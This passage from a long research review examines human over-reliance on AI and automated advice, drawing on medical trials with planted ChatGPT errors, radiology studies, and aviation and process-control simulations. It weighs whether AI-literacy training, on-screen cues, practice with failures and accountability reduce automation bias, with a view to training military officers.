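The averages also appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Since the errors could not mislead doctors who did not consult it, the gap on these cases may have been around 40 points among doctors who did.

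### Why the trial does not measure the course

If untrained doctors would have shown a gap of 28 points, the course halved the gap. If they would have shown 14, it had no effect, and if they would have shown 7, it doubled the gap. The trial is compatible with all three possibilities. *Augmentation or erosion* also concludes that the trial neither estimates the effect of training nor shows that training is ineffective.

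The trial also had no group working without AI, which makes the gap harder to interpret. An earlier trial by Qazi's team included one. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 58 trained doctors, some using a language model alongside conventional resources and the others using conventional resources only. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points.

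In the later trial, even a doctor who spotted every planted error would have had no correct advice in three of the six cases. If correct advice adds 27.5 points per case, losing it in half the cases lowers the average by 13.75 points, close to the observed gap of 14.0. In principle, the whole gap could have arisen without any doctor accepting a wrong diagnosis.

The close match is partly luck, because the trials used different doctors and may have used different cases and marking. Some doctors very probably accepted planted diagnoses, but the published scores don't show how many. The researchers could find out by counting how often a doctor's leading diagnosis was the planted one. In the talk abstract *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, Qazi (2026) obscures the problem by calling the comparison group "unassisted", although those doctors could consult error-free advice.

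Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to conditions that included correct AI explanations, misleading ones and none. The group with no explanations provides the missing comparison. Misleading explanations lowered accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over having none. At least for these students, the lack of good advice could not explain the harm from bad advice.

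Such harm may be the ordinary effect of wrong information and have little to do with machines. A doctor who hears a mistaken opinion from a colleague, or reads a mistaken laboratory report, will also diagnose less accurately. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. The West Point cadets also treated AI and human advisers much alike. If the problem is wrong advice in general, lessons on how language models work address only part of it, and practice in checking any recommendation against the evidence might help more.

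### The search for a course effect

Both groups in the earlier trial had taken the AI-literacy course, but only one could use the model, so the 27.5-point gain is the effect of access to the model among trained doctors. In a talk abstract, Qazi mistakenly attributes the gain to the course.

A comparison with American doctors offers a weak hint that training helps people use an AI model. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues, which did not test training, in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it. The trained Pakistani doctors gained far more, but they had a newer model, and those without it scored so low that there was much more room to improve. The model alone outscored the doctors who used it by about 16 points in the American trial and 11.5 in the Pakistani one, so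 even trained doctors left a good deal of correct advice unused or failed to draw it out of the model. However, LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, reports that physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, which involved warning signs and context that it seems to have missed.

Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, gave 326 physicians from 39 countries a 1.5-hour online course in which they were told to examine AI answers and the reasoning behind them before accepting anything. Average test scores rose from 56.9% before the course to 77.6% after it. But the doctors could use ChatGPT only in the second test, and that access alone could explain a rise of that size. The study also had no untrained group and did not test the doctors with deliberately wrong advice.

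*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a lecture and practice exercise for 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun their hospital placements. After the lecture, on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for one case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. The students who had done worst at first improved most, though they also had the most room to improve.

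Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence, because those who got better and those who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the rest did. This is weak evidence, since the students were rating how much the AI had influenced them, and anyone who changed their ranking after consulting it could truthfully answer "a lot". The 26 students whose accuracy fell are better evidence that a lecture does not prevent errors. However, there was no group that skipped the lecture, so it is unknown whether more students would have got worse without it.

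One registered trial randomly assigns doctors to AI-literacy training. Tundra Space's *Large Language Model Assistance for Clinical Decision-Making Among Rural Physicians* lists a study of 240 doctors in China, due to run from July to September 2026 with the language model DeepSeek-V4. Its brief course covers the limits of language models, how to verify their answers and the high-risk situations in which doctors should not rely on them. If one group uses the model after the course and another uses it without the course, comparing them will give a sound estimate of the course's effect. No results appear to be public yet. The listing describes a test of overall clinical decision-making and mentions no errors planted in the model's advice, so the trial may show that trained doctors make better decisions without showing whether they over-rely less on the model.

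Measuring over-reliance would take four groups, with and without the course and with and without planted errors. The quantity of interest is then a difference between two gaps:

Reduction due to the course = gap among untrained doctors − gap among trained doctors

Such differences are hard to measure precisely. In the Pakistani trial, the confidence interval for one gap, measured in 44 doctors, implies a standard error of about 2.9 points. With another 44 untrained doctors, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.9² + 2.9²), or about 4.1 points. A trial of that size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if the reduction were about 11.5 points or more. Detecting a course that halved the gap, from 14 points to 7, would take about 240 doctors in total, the number in the Chinese trial.

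### A warning beside the advice

People have to remember their training when they need it, whereas an on-screen cue can appear at that moment, and Qazi's team has tested this kind of cue. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 doctors who had already had AI training. They diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time the recommendations contained serious errors in three cases for both groups. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. The rating averaged the judgements of three language models from different families.

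Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be very small. Both groups were trained, so this gain is on top of any from the training. It is about half the size of the gap in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different doctors and different versions of ChatGPT. The trial does not show how untrained doctors would have responded to the cues. The overall score also does not show whether the cues made anyone reject good advice, or whether the benchmark figure added anything to the traffic light.

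The cues did more than remind doctors to be careful, because the rating was based on three other models' judgments of the same case. A doctor who followed the light without thinking would have done well in this trial, but would have been over-relying on the light instead of ChatGPT. Using planted errors may also have made the method look more effective than it is. Other models are likely to detect a mistake that a researcher has inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may be worse at detecting ChatGPT's own mistakes, since models trained on similar material can make the same ones.

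Still, the rating gave doctors information about the particular case, which the "well tested" label in the West Point experiment did not give cadets. AI-literacy training would not supply that information. An army could give officers a useful cue only if it had a second source, such as another sensor or a separately built system, that tended to disagree when the first was wrong.

Clinicians may also learn from aids of this kind. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a system called AI Consult, which checked clinicians' decisions during real patient visits and marked serious concerns in red. Over time, clinicians who used it had fewer visits in which the first check came up red, so they were apparently avoiding common mistakes before any alert appeared. The clinicians who most often left red warnings uncorrected regressed towards the end, possibly because they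 had never been very engaged.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes a contrary case, a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists whose clinics introduced software that detects adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the software's introduction, and in 22.4% of those performed without it in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so the patients or the season might account for some of the drop. The outcomes may also differ because AI Consult responded to decisions clinicians had already made, whereas the colonoscopy software points at tissue while the doctor is still looking. People seem more likely to keep their own skill when an aid lets them decide first.

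### Clinical experience

The mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, discussed earlier, did not randomly assign experience, but it is still one of the clearest measurements of how wrong advice affects professionals. To win the radiologists' trust, the study first had them read 10 mammograms for which the supposed AI always suggested the right category. They then read 40 more, and it suggested the wrong category for 12 of them.

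| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups look equally competent when the suggestion is right. Beginners may have matched the experts only because they relied on the suggestions. If so, the same reliance that badly hurt their ratings in 12 cases helped them in the other 28, and a course that only made them warier would have taken away some of that help. Even the very experienced doctors got fewer than half the cases right when the advice was wrong, so experience alone doesn't reliably protect against bad advice.

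Experience looks more helpful in a study of trainee radiologists. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, had 20 residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a placement in breast radiology. For each case, residents were randomly shown either a sensible estimate or one at least 33 percentage points away from it.

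| | Sensible estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early residents: right choice of follow-up | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents: right choice of follow-up | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Early residents: median confidence in the estimate (1 to 5) | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced residents: median confidence in the estimate (1 to 5) | 5 | 1 |

The confidence ratings are the most informative part of the study. People who had only become more cautious, like Lund in the earlier example, would have given low ratings to good and bad estimates alike. The advanced residents gave the highest rating to the good ones and the lowest to the bad ones, which looks much more like Sato. They knew more about breast imaging, though nothing in the study suggests that they knew more about AI. Someone who can work out the answer from the report can see when the machine is wrong.

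Even when the AI gave a sensible estimate, early residents put only 44% of cancer cases into the right category, so part of their difficulty was with the task itself. When residents chose the right category despite a wrong estimate, 19.4% of their answers still included the follow-up that the AI's error implied. An officer could similarly recognise an aircraft correctly and still act on the system's mistaken assessment of the threat.

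The numbers are small, and Atman and colleagues tested the reading of text rather than images, using an unsupervised online form. Residents also weren't randomly assigned to levels of experience. But early and advanced residents all chose and entered the same specialty, so selection is a smaller concern than when cadets are compared with the general public.

Other studies mostly found that experience helps. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections in which the AI was right 86% of the time, medical students were the most likely to follow wrong advice and to fail to accept right advice, followed by the least experienced physicians. This again suggests that more experienced physicians are better at telling right advice from wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians' accuracy held steady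 when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, is an exception. It reports a 16.4% rate of wrong changes after wrong AI guidance, with no statistically significant difference between experts and other examiners.

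This is awkward for a commissioning programme because its students lack experience. A third-year cadet resembles an early resident more than an advanced one. An academy can give cadets 20 hours of teaching about AI but not four years of experience identifying targets. The medical results suggest leaving at least some of the teaching until later, when officers learn a specific job and can practise it until they are able to judge a machine's answer themselves.

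Expertise offers less protection when the AI misses a problem. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten qualified screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 breast scans with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Neither of the Pakistani trials with planted errors was designed to test for such omission errors.

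## Practice with failing automation in aviation and process control

Pilots and plant operators worked with automated advisers for decades before doctors had chatbots. Researchers who study them have compared a group warned that a machine could fail with a group given the same warning plus practice in which it did fail. The medical trials did not make this comparison. An academy can give the warning in a lecture, but the practice requires an exercise.

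### Why a warning may not be enough

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, which gains nothing when the advice is right. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, describe how this could lead people to stop checking. Someone who finds the advice correct several times checks a little less, and then less again if nothing goes wrong. A failure makes them check more, because it shows the harm that can follow from an unchecked answer. On this account, each correct recommendation weakens the effect of a warning given at the start of a course. Lyell and Coiera's review, discussed earlier, is consistent with this, since it found that constantly accurate automation produced more errors than automation of varying accuracy.

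People can also follow a machine that they know is fallible. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simple flight simulation with 80 students. Half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Over 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that it could fail and that their gauges and map were always accurate. They estimated that 82% of its instructions were appropriate, when 94% were. Yet on average they followed 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without an aid missed 0.2.

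Among the students with the aid, those who thought it had given more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text describes this the wrong way round, as if people who thought the aid more reliable had made fewer errors. Awareness of failures might protect people from these errors, or people who were checking their gauges anyway might have noticed more of the failures.

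Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes pilots who were reminded of five other signs of an engine fire, yet virtually all of them shut down an engine in response to a false alert. In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. This is consistent with years of mostly reliable automation weakening pilots' monitoring, though experienced pilots may differ in other ways.

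### Telling people to verify

In a second experiment, Skitka varied what 144 students were told about the aid before they flew, alone or in pairs. One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. A third group was also told they must check, and was taught about automation bias, its two kinds of error and how to prevent them.

| What participants heard | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | Share |
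|---|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 | 64% |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 | 55% |
| How automation bias works, and you must check the aid | 2.59 | 43% |

People taught about the bias made about a third fewer commission errors than people given the ordinary instructions, but the evidence is weaker than Skitka reports. Skitka gives an F statistic (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of 12.80, while the published averages and standard deviations, with 32 pairs or individuals per group, give only about 3.8. That is still statistically significant (p is about 0.03), as is the difference between the top and bottom rows. The difference between the second and third rows could easily be due to chance, so it is unclear whether explaining the bias added any benefit beyond ordering people to check.

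None of the instructions had a significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is surprising, because the third group had been told specifically to watch the gauges even when the aid gave no alert. However, the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two of the groups only if errors fell by about 1.3, or more than two-thirds of the average.

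Two other safeguards also failed to reduce either kind of error. The first was the word "Verify", which half the participants saw beside every instruction from the aid, right or wrong. It therefore did not show which instructions needed attention, as the traffic light in the Pakistani trial did. The second was the addition of another person, who also had 75 multiplication problems to work on and may have had little attention to spare. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in a journal article, *Automation bias and errors* (2000).

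Without figures for how often each group ignored correct instructions, it is unclear whether the taught students judged the aid better or just followed it less. Students could do well in this task by ignoring the aid and reading the gauges, which were always right. An officer who ignored a targeting system might not have an equally reliable source to use instead.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and affects experts as well as beginners. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* similarly reports that efforts to make people verify automated advice have had little success. Skitka's results are consistent with this if prevention means eliminating the bias, since even the taught students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a fall from 64% to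 43% would be well worth having, and experiments in which people experienced a failure have produced larger falls.

### One fault, step by step

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with an automated aid that raised alarms, diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, before working with it for 100 minutes.

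Fourteen faults occurred in those 100 minutes. The aid gave no alarm for faults 10 and 13 and a wrong diagnosis for fault 14, and it handled the other eleven correctly. Fault 14 went like this:

1. Part of the life-support system breaks down and an alarm comes on. The student clicks an icon to confirm having noticed it.
2. The aid displays a diagnosis and a list of actions, which include controlling the affected part by hand and ordering a particular repair. This time the diagnosis is wrong.
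3. The student can check it against tank levels, gas flows and a graph of the past four minutes. Each reading stays hidden until the student clicks on it, and then appears for ten seconds. The researchers know which readings would confirm or refute the diagnosis, so they can count how many of these the student opens.
4. The student chooses a repair from a menu. Choosing the one that the aid recommends is a commission error.

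Meanwhile, the student has to write down a reading every minute and click a symbol whenever it appears. These extra tasks matter because, according to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency arises when manual work competes with the automated task for a person's attention.

Of the 23 students, 17 (74%) ordered the wrong repair. Most of them had not opened all the readings they needed, but about a fifth had opened every one. During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the students who later caught its mistake had opened 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% among those who later made the error. Only six students caught the mistake, so these averages are rough, but they suggest that a habit of checking formed during routine work protects people when the advice is wrong.

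### What changed when people met a failure

Bahner and colleagues told all the students in this experiment that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also gave no alarm for two of the ten faults during practice. To make sure these students noticed, the researchers asked them to record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute practice unit. The feedback matters because a person who overlooks a missed alarm and never hears about it learns nothing from the failure.

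Reichenbach and colleagues used a wrong diagnosis as the early failure instead of a missed alarm. Their 88 engineering students had passed a 45-minute test in which they managed faults without the aid. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check a diagnosis before confirming it. For half of the students, the aid then misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

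The table compares students who met a failure with students who had only the warning.

| Outcome | Two missed alarms (Bahner and colleagues) | One wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when the aid showed no fault | 19.1 against 14.4 | No figures |
| Share of relevant readings opened to check a diagnosis | About 60% in both groups | 97.4% against 92.0% |
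| Commission errors | About 74% in both groups | 4.5% against 20.4% |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 18% against 80% | No missed alarms in the test |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 18% against 22% | No missed alarms in the test |

Missed alarms in practice made students watch the system more closely when no alarm was on, and far fewer of them overlooked the first missed alarm in the test. These students checked the aid's diagnoses no more than the others did. The percentages imply that the researchers counted only ten of the warned students at the first missed alarm, although there should have been 12. Even if the other two noticed the fault, 67% of the warned students overlooked it, far more than the 18% of those who had met missed alarms in practice.

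By the second missed alarm, the warned students did nearly as well as those who had practiced. In this simulation, an untreated fault pushes a reading such as pressure or oxygen out of its safe range, so most students who overlooked the first fault presumably found out. They apparently learned about as much from that one surprise during the test as the others had learned from practice. Practice is still clearly better for an officer, who would otherwise have to learn this from a real failure.

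Commission errors are harder to interpret. By fault 14, everyone had met two missed alarms in the test itself, so the groups differed less than they had at the start. The sample was also too small to rule out a difference of more than 30 percentage points in either direction. The first nine faults provide better evidence because the test had not yet produced any failure. Both groups checked the diagnoses equally thoroughly during those faults, so practice with missed alarms had apparently not made students more suspicious of the diagnoses.

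An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, reversed the arrangement. Some participants received wrong diagnoses during training, and they later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only been told that it might fail. But they did not check the system more often when the aid showed no fault. Together, the two experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the particular function that failed. Bahner and colleagues consider this desirable, because an aid with a poor alarm may still diagnose well. Training should therefore include a failure of every function on which people will depend.

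The students who made omission errors were also no more likely than the others to make the commission error. With 23 people, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the West Point cadets, who resisted wrong advice, may be no better than other people at noticing what a system has missed.

### How strong the effect of one wrong diagnosis is

The fall from 20.4% to 4.5% in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here that experiencing a failure reduces commission errors. The researchers randomly assigned students to experience the early failure or not, and gave both groups the same warning. But the result depends on 11 errors, nine among the 44 students who had only the warning and two among the 44 who also experienced a failure. The true reduction could be anywhere from about 3 to 29 percentage points. Their chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.02. An exact test,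 which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.049, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Far fewer of the students with only a warning followed the wrong diagnosis here than in the 2008 experiment, where about three-quarters did. They also opened 92% of the relevant readings, compared with about 60% in 2008. One possible reason is that they had all shown they could manage faults without the aid. The experiments also differed in other ways, such as the aid in the later one carrying out the repair itself once the student had confirmed its diagnosis. Still, the gap between the experiments (about 54 points) is more than three times the effect of the early failure (16 points), so skill at the task may matter more than experience of failure. Skill also seemed to protect the advanced radiology residents.

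Reichenbach and colleagues expected more commission errors after a longer run of correct advice, but did not find them.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Warning and an early wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

The students trusted the aid more as it repeatedly gave correct advice, but they checked its diagnoses about as thoroughly at the end of the session as at the beginning. This is evidence against the idea that each correct recommendation steadily reduces checking, at least over two hours and among students who knew they were in an experiment. Whether a person has ever seen the aid fail may matter more than how many correct answers they have seen. That would also fit Lyell and Coiera's finding, because people who use constantly accurate automation never see it fail.

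### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Reichenbach and colleagues found that people can open all the right readings without properly checking them, so a trainer who sees only which readings trainees open may wrongly conclude that they are checking. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, then asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not correctly recall what they saw. Three of these four said that nitrogen flow was normal, although it was much too low, a sign of a different fault. The last student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis but accepted it anyway and could not clearly explain why.

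When the pilots that Mosier and colleagues tested described how they had reached their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had not been there. Someone who expects the machine to be right may therefore see a normal reading, or remember a warning sign, that was not there, because it would agree with the advice.

This could help explain why the aid's early failure in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment reduced errors by 16 points but raised the share of readings opened by only 5. Students who had seen the aid fail may have paid more attention to readings that the others opened out of routine. Too few students made errors for the experiment to establish this, but it does suggest that people ordered to verify can check readings without thinking much about them. An instructor could ask trainees to state what each reading shows and whether it agrees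 with the diagnosis before they confirm the diagnosis, and later test whether this reduces errors more than the order to verify does.

### How long the effect lasts and whether it transfers

In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who experienced an early automation failure were still checking more thoroughly up to two hours and 20 correct diagnoses later. Their trust dropped sharply after the failure but recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. A trainer who relied on a trust questionnaire might therefore conclude that the lesson had worn off even though the trainees were still checking carefully.

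Neither experiment tested anyone on a later day. Bahner and colleagues ran the practice and the test in the same session, and Reichenbach and colleagues made the early failure part of the test session. An officer might use a reliable system for months before it makes a serious mistake, and two hours in a laboratory is weak evidence of how carefully the officer would still be checking its advice by then. Checking could fade as the system keeps giving correct advice, or it could become a lasting routine.

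The evidence on whether the lesson transfers to other systems is more discouraging. Both experiments tested people on the system they had seen fail. A missed alarm did not make students check the same aid's diagnoses, so a failure in one piece of software seems unlikely to make them check a different one. However, people may see two systems as more alike than an alarm and a diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also cite Muir and Moray's 1996 finding that distrust did spread between separate functions of a system, so how far the lesson transfers is unsettled.

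Cadets do not know which systems they will use, so an academy could teach habits that apply to any system, such as forming an independent view before reading the recommendation. But the experiments with the life-support simulation are evidence for practising with the system people will operate, which most officers could do only after commissioning.

### Putting failures into training

*Safety behaviours human factor for pilots 10 design automation* (2021), guidance from Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, stresses that pilots need to understand the strengths and limitations of technology and that training should take these into account. It also has sections on the "automation paradox" and on confusion about which mode the automation is in. The life-support experiments suggest that understanding the limitations is not enough on its own, because all the students in them knew that the aid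 could fail.

*Check the box!*, a study of software for selecting job applicants, argues that employers should tell users about possible system errors. It supports this with research in which people who had experienced errors during training checked more carefully afterwards, but that research is not evidence that telling people about errors works. In the life-support experiments, the groups that had only been told about possible errors did worse. Information may still be useful, as some of the short AI-literacy texts were.

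Instructors cannot rely on failures turning up by themselves. If a system is wrong in a proportion e of cases and its errors are independent, the chance of meeting at least one error in n cases is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

A trainee who works through ten cases with a system that is wrong 2% of the time has only an 18% chance of seeing an error. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 150 cases, and more if the trainee needs to see both a wrong recommendation and a missed alarm. Because errors become rarer as a system improves, trainers have to rely more on planted ones.

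Planting too many errors in the aid's advice during practice could cause algorithm aversion. In Bahner and colleagues' practice sessions, the aid missed a fifth of the faults. If a real system misses 1% of its targets, trainees who practise with one that misses 20% may learn to doubt it too much. The reports of both life-support experiments omit how often students rejected a correct diagnosis, so they do not show whether experiencing failures has this effect. Encouragingly, students who had met a wrong diagnosis did not take significantly longer to decide. But students who had met missed alarms opened about a third more readings per minute when the aid showed no fault, and an officer watching several screens may not have enough attention for the extra checks.

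Reichenbach and colleagues' results suggest that a single planted failure might be enough to change how people check automation, at least for the rest of a session. An instructor could therefore plant one error for each of a system's functions, explain it afterwards and tell trainees how often the real system fails. For a system that detects aircraft, classifies them and recommends a response, this would mean one missed aircraft, one misclassified aircraft and one unsuitable recommendation. Trainees would need to be able to discover each error from other information. Otherwise they would learn only that the system sometimes fails, which an instructor could tell them in a lecture.

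An academy could test how long the effect of this kind of practice lasts and how well it transfers to other systems. It could give all its cadets the warning, expose half of them to a planted failure as well, and test everyone several months later, some on the same software and others on a different system. Only the first wrong recommendation in the test would show how cadets respond after months without a failure, because they might learn from it before the second. If the effect were still as large as in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, the academy would need about 64 cadets in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it with one wrong recommendation per cadet. If half the effect had worn off, it would need about 340 in each.

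## Accountability, career incentives and life-or-death stakes

Cadets may take machine advice seriously even without a staged failure, because they know that as officers they may one day depend on such software when a mistake could kill them or somebody else. Kahn and colleagues give this as one reason they expect cadets to do better than the public. If they are right, part of the cadets' advantage comes from the career they are entering, and an employer whose staff have less to fear from a wrong answer could not reproduce that part by copying West Point's courses.

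### What the motive argument claims

Kahn and colleagues argue that the cadets' "set career trajectory" gives them a reason to learn when to trust AI tools. This can explain the results of the aircraft task only if the cadets had acted on that reason by their third year.

This last step is the weakest. A cadet can want to use a system properly without knowing when it is wrong, and cadets have usually not seen the systems they will use. A highly motivated cadet could settle on a poor rule, such as always trusting their own eyes. An officer may die from ignoring a correct warning or from following a wrong one, so the incentive should reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance, but the aircraft task gives clear evidence only about following wrong advice.

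The argument also combines three pressures that can occur separately. A career incentive is the expectation of needing a skill years from now. Accountability means having to justify a decision to someone who can reward or punish it. The stakes are the harm a wrong decision would cause. A student pilot in a simulator has a career incentive and answers to an instructor, but is in no physical danger. Someone driving alone with a failing engine is in danger but doesn't have to justify their decisions to anyone.

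In the West Point experiment, wrong answers had no consequences. Apart from any wish to please the course director, the career incentive was the only pressure that could have affected the cadets' answers, through habits they had formed before the survey.

Experiments on accountability and stakes do not isolate the career incentive of expecting to become an officer, because they change what people face during the task. Comparing West Point cadets with ROTC cadets, who also expect to become officers but follow a different curriculum, would partly test its effect. If the expectation is enough to explain how West Point cadets perform on the aircraft task, ROTC cadets should do about as well.

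In a stronger study, an instructor would tell a randomly chosen half of a class that they will operate a particular targeting aid in next month's exercise, and tell the rest that they will operate the radios. Everyone would then practise with the aid for an hour and take a test on it. If the future operators followed wrong advice less often and also rejected correct advice less often, the prospect of using the aid would have made them better at judging it.

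### Being answerable for a decision

Working with a machine can make people feel less responsible. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that accountability could erode if computers weaken users' sense of moral agency. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a related idea, moral buffering. An operator who defers to a machine can share the blame with the system or the commanders who authorised it, and so avoid some of the guilt if things go badly.

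Skitka's flight simulation offers some support for this. After the flights, Skitka asked the students who had used the automated aid whether it had let them off-load responsibility for their tasks. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more events that it failed to announce (0.44). Off-loading responsibility may have caused these errors, but students who had followed the aid throughout might also have described their behaviour this way afterwards, whatever their reason.

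Holding people accountable might reverse the effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), again with a simulated flight task. Participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to check the machine. An officer held accountable mainly for the number of targets processed in a shift has no such reason, and might check less than an officer who isn't held accountable at all.

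The result did not carry over to professionals. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots used to computerised cockpits, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots already answer for their decisions at work, so an experimenter's demand may have added little, and the same could be true of officers. The pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did double-check it more and make fewer errors. However, this finding came only from a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

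*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment closer to a military task, in which 52 undergraduates identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable.

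Someone who always followed the 60% aid would make 40 errors in 100 cases, against 20 with the 80% aid. Accountable students seem to have avoided these extra errors. They may have checked each recommendation, or they may have ignored both aids and relied on their own judgment, which would waste most of the better aid's benefit. The total number of errors does not show which they did. The groups were also small, with about 13 students for each combination of aid and accountability if the researchers divided them evenly.

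Merely reminding people of their responsibility may do less. In an experiment on selecting job applicants, decision-makers who were told about the software's possible errors checked its output more thoroughly, but those who were told about their responsibility did not.

### Blame can make people cautious without making them discerning

The effect of accountability also depends on which mistakes attract blame. Suppose that an officer believes a piece of advice is right with probability p. Following it if it is wrong brings an amount of blame F, and rejecting it if it is right brings an amount R. An officer who wants to minimise expected blame should follow the advice only when:

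p > F / (F + R)

If following wrong advice and rejecting right advice bring equal blame, an officer who wants to minimize blame should follow advice that seems at least 50% likely to be right. If following wrong advice brings three times as much blame, the cut-off rises to 75%. With a higher cut-off, the officer follows less wrong advice (fewer commission errors) but rejects more right advice (more under-reliance). The officer gets better at telling right advice from wrong only by also gathering better evidence.

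Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research that consistently finds people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. When a machine recommends a strike, following it wrongly is a harmful action, so F is larger than R and the officer has a reason to be wary. When a machine classifies an approaching aircraft as harmless, following it wrongly means failing to act, so F is smaller than R. If the three-to-one ratio is reversed in this way, the cut-off falls to 25%. Under the same system of accountability, an officer could therefore be too suspicious of advice to shoot and too trusting of advice to hold fire.

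Superiors can make miscalibrated reliance worse if they judge officers only by results. An officer who sensibly follows a targeting system that is right 95% of the time will still be wrong in one case out of 20. Punishing the officer for that case teaches others to reject the system more often. An army that wants calibrated reliance would do better to check whether officers looked at the available evidence, after successful decisions as well as failed ones.

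### Imagined danger

People might examine a machine's advice more critically when the stakes are high. To test how stakes affect people's choices, Skitka used written scenarios in which a computer and ordinary gauges disagreed. The scenarios stated how reliable each source was, so nobody had to look for the contrary evidence.

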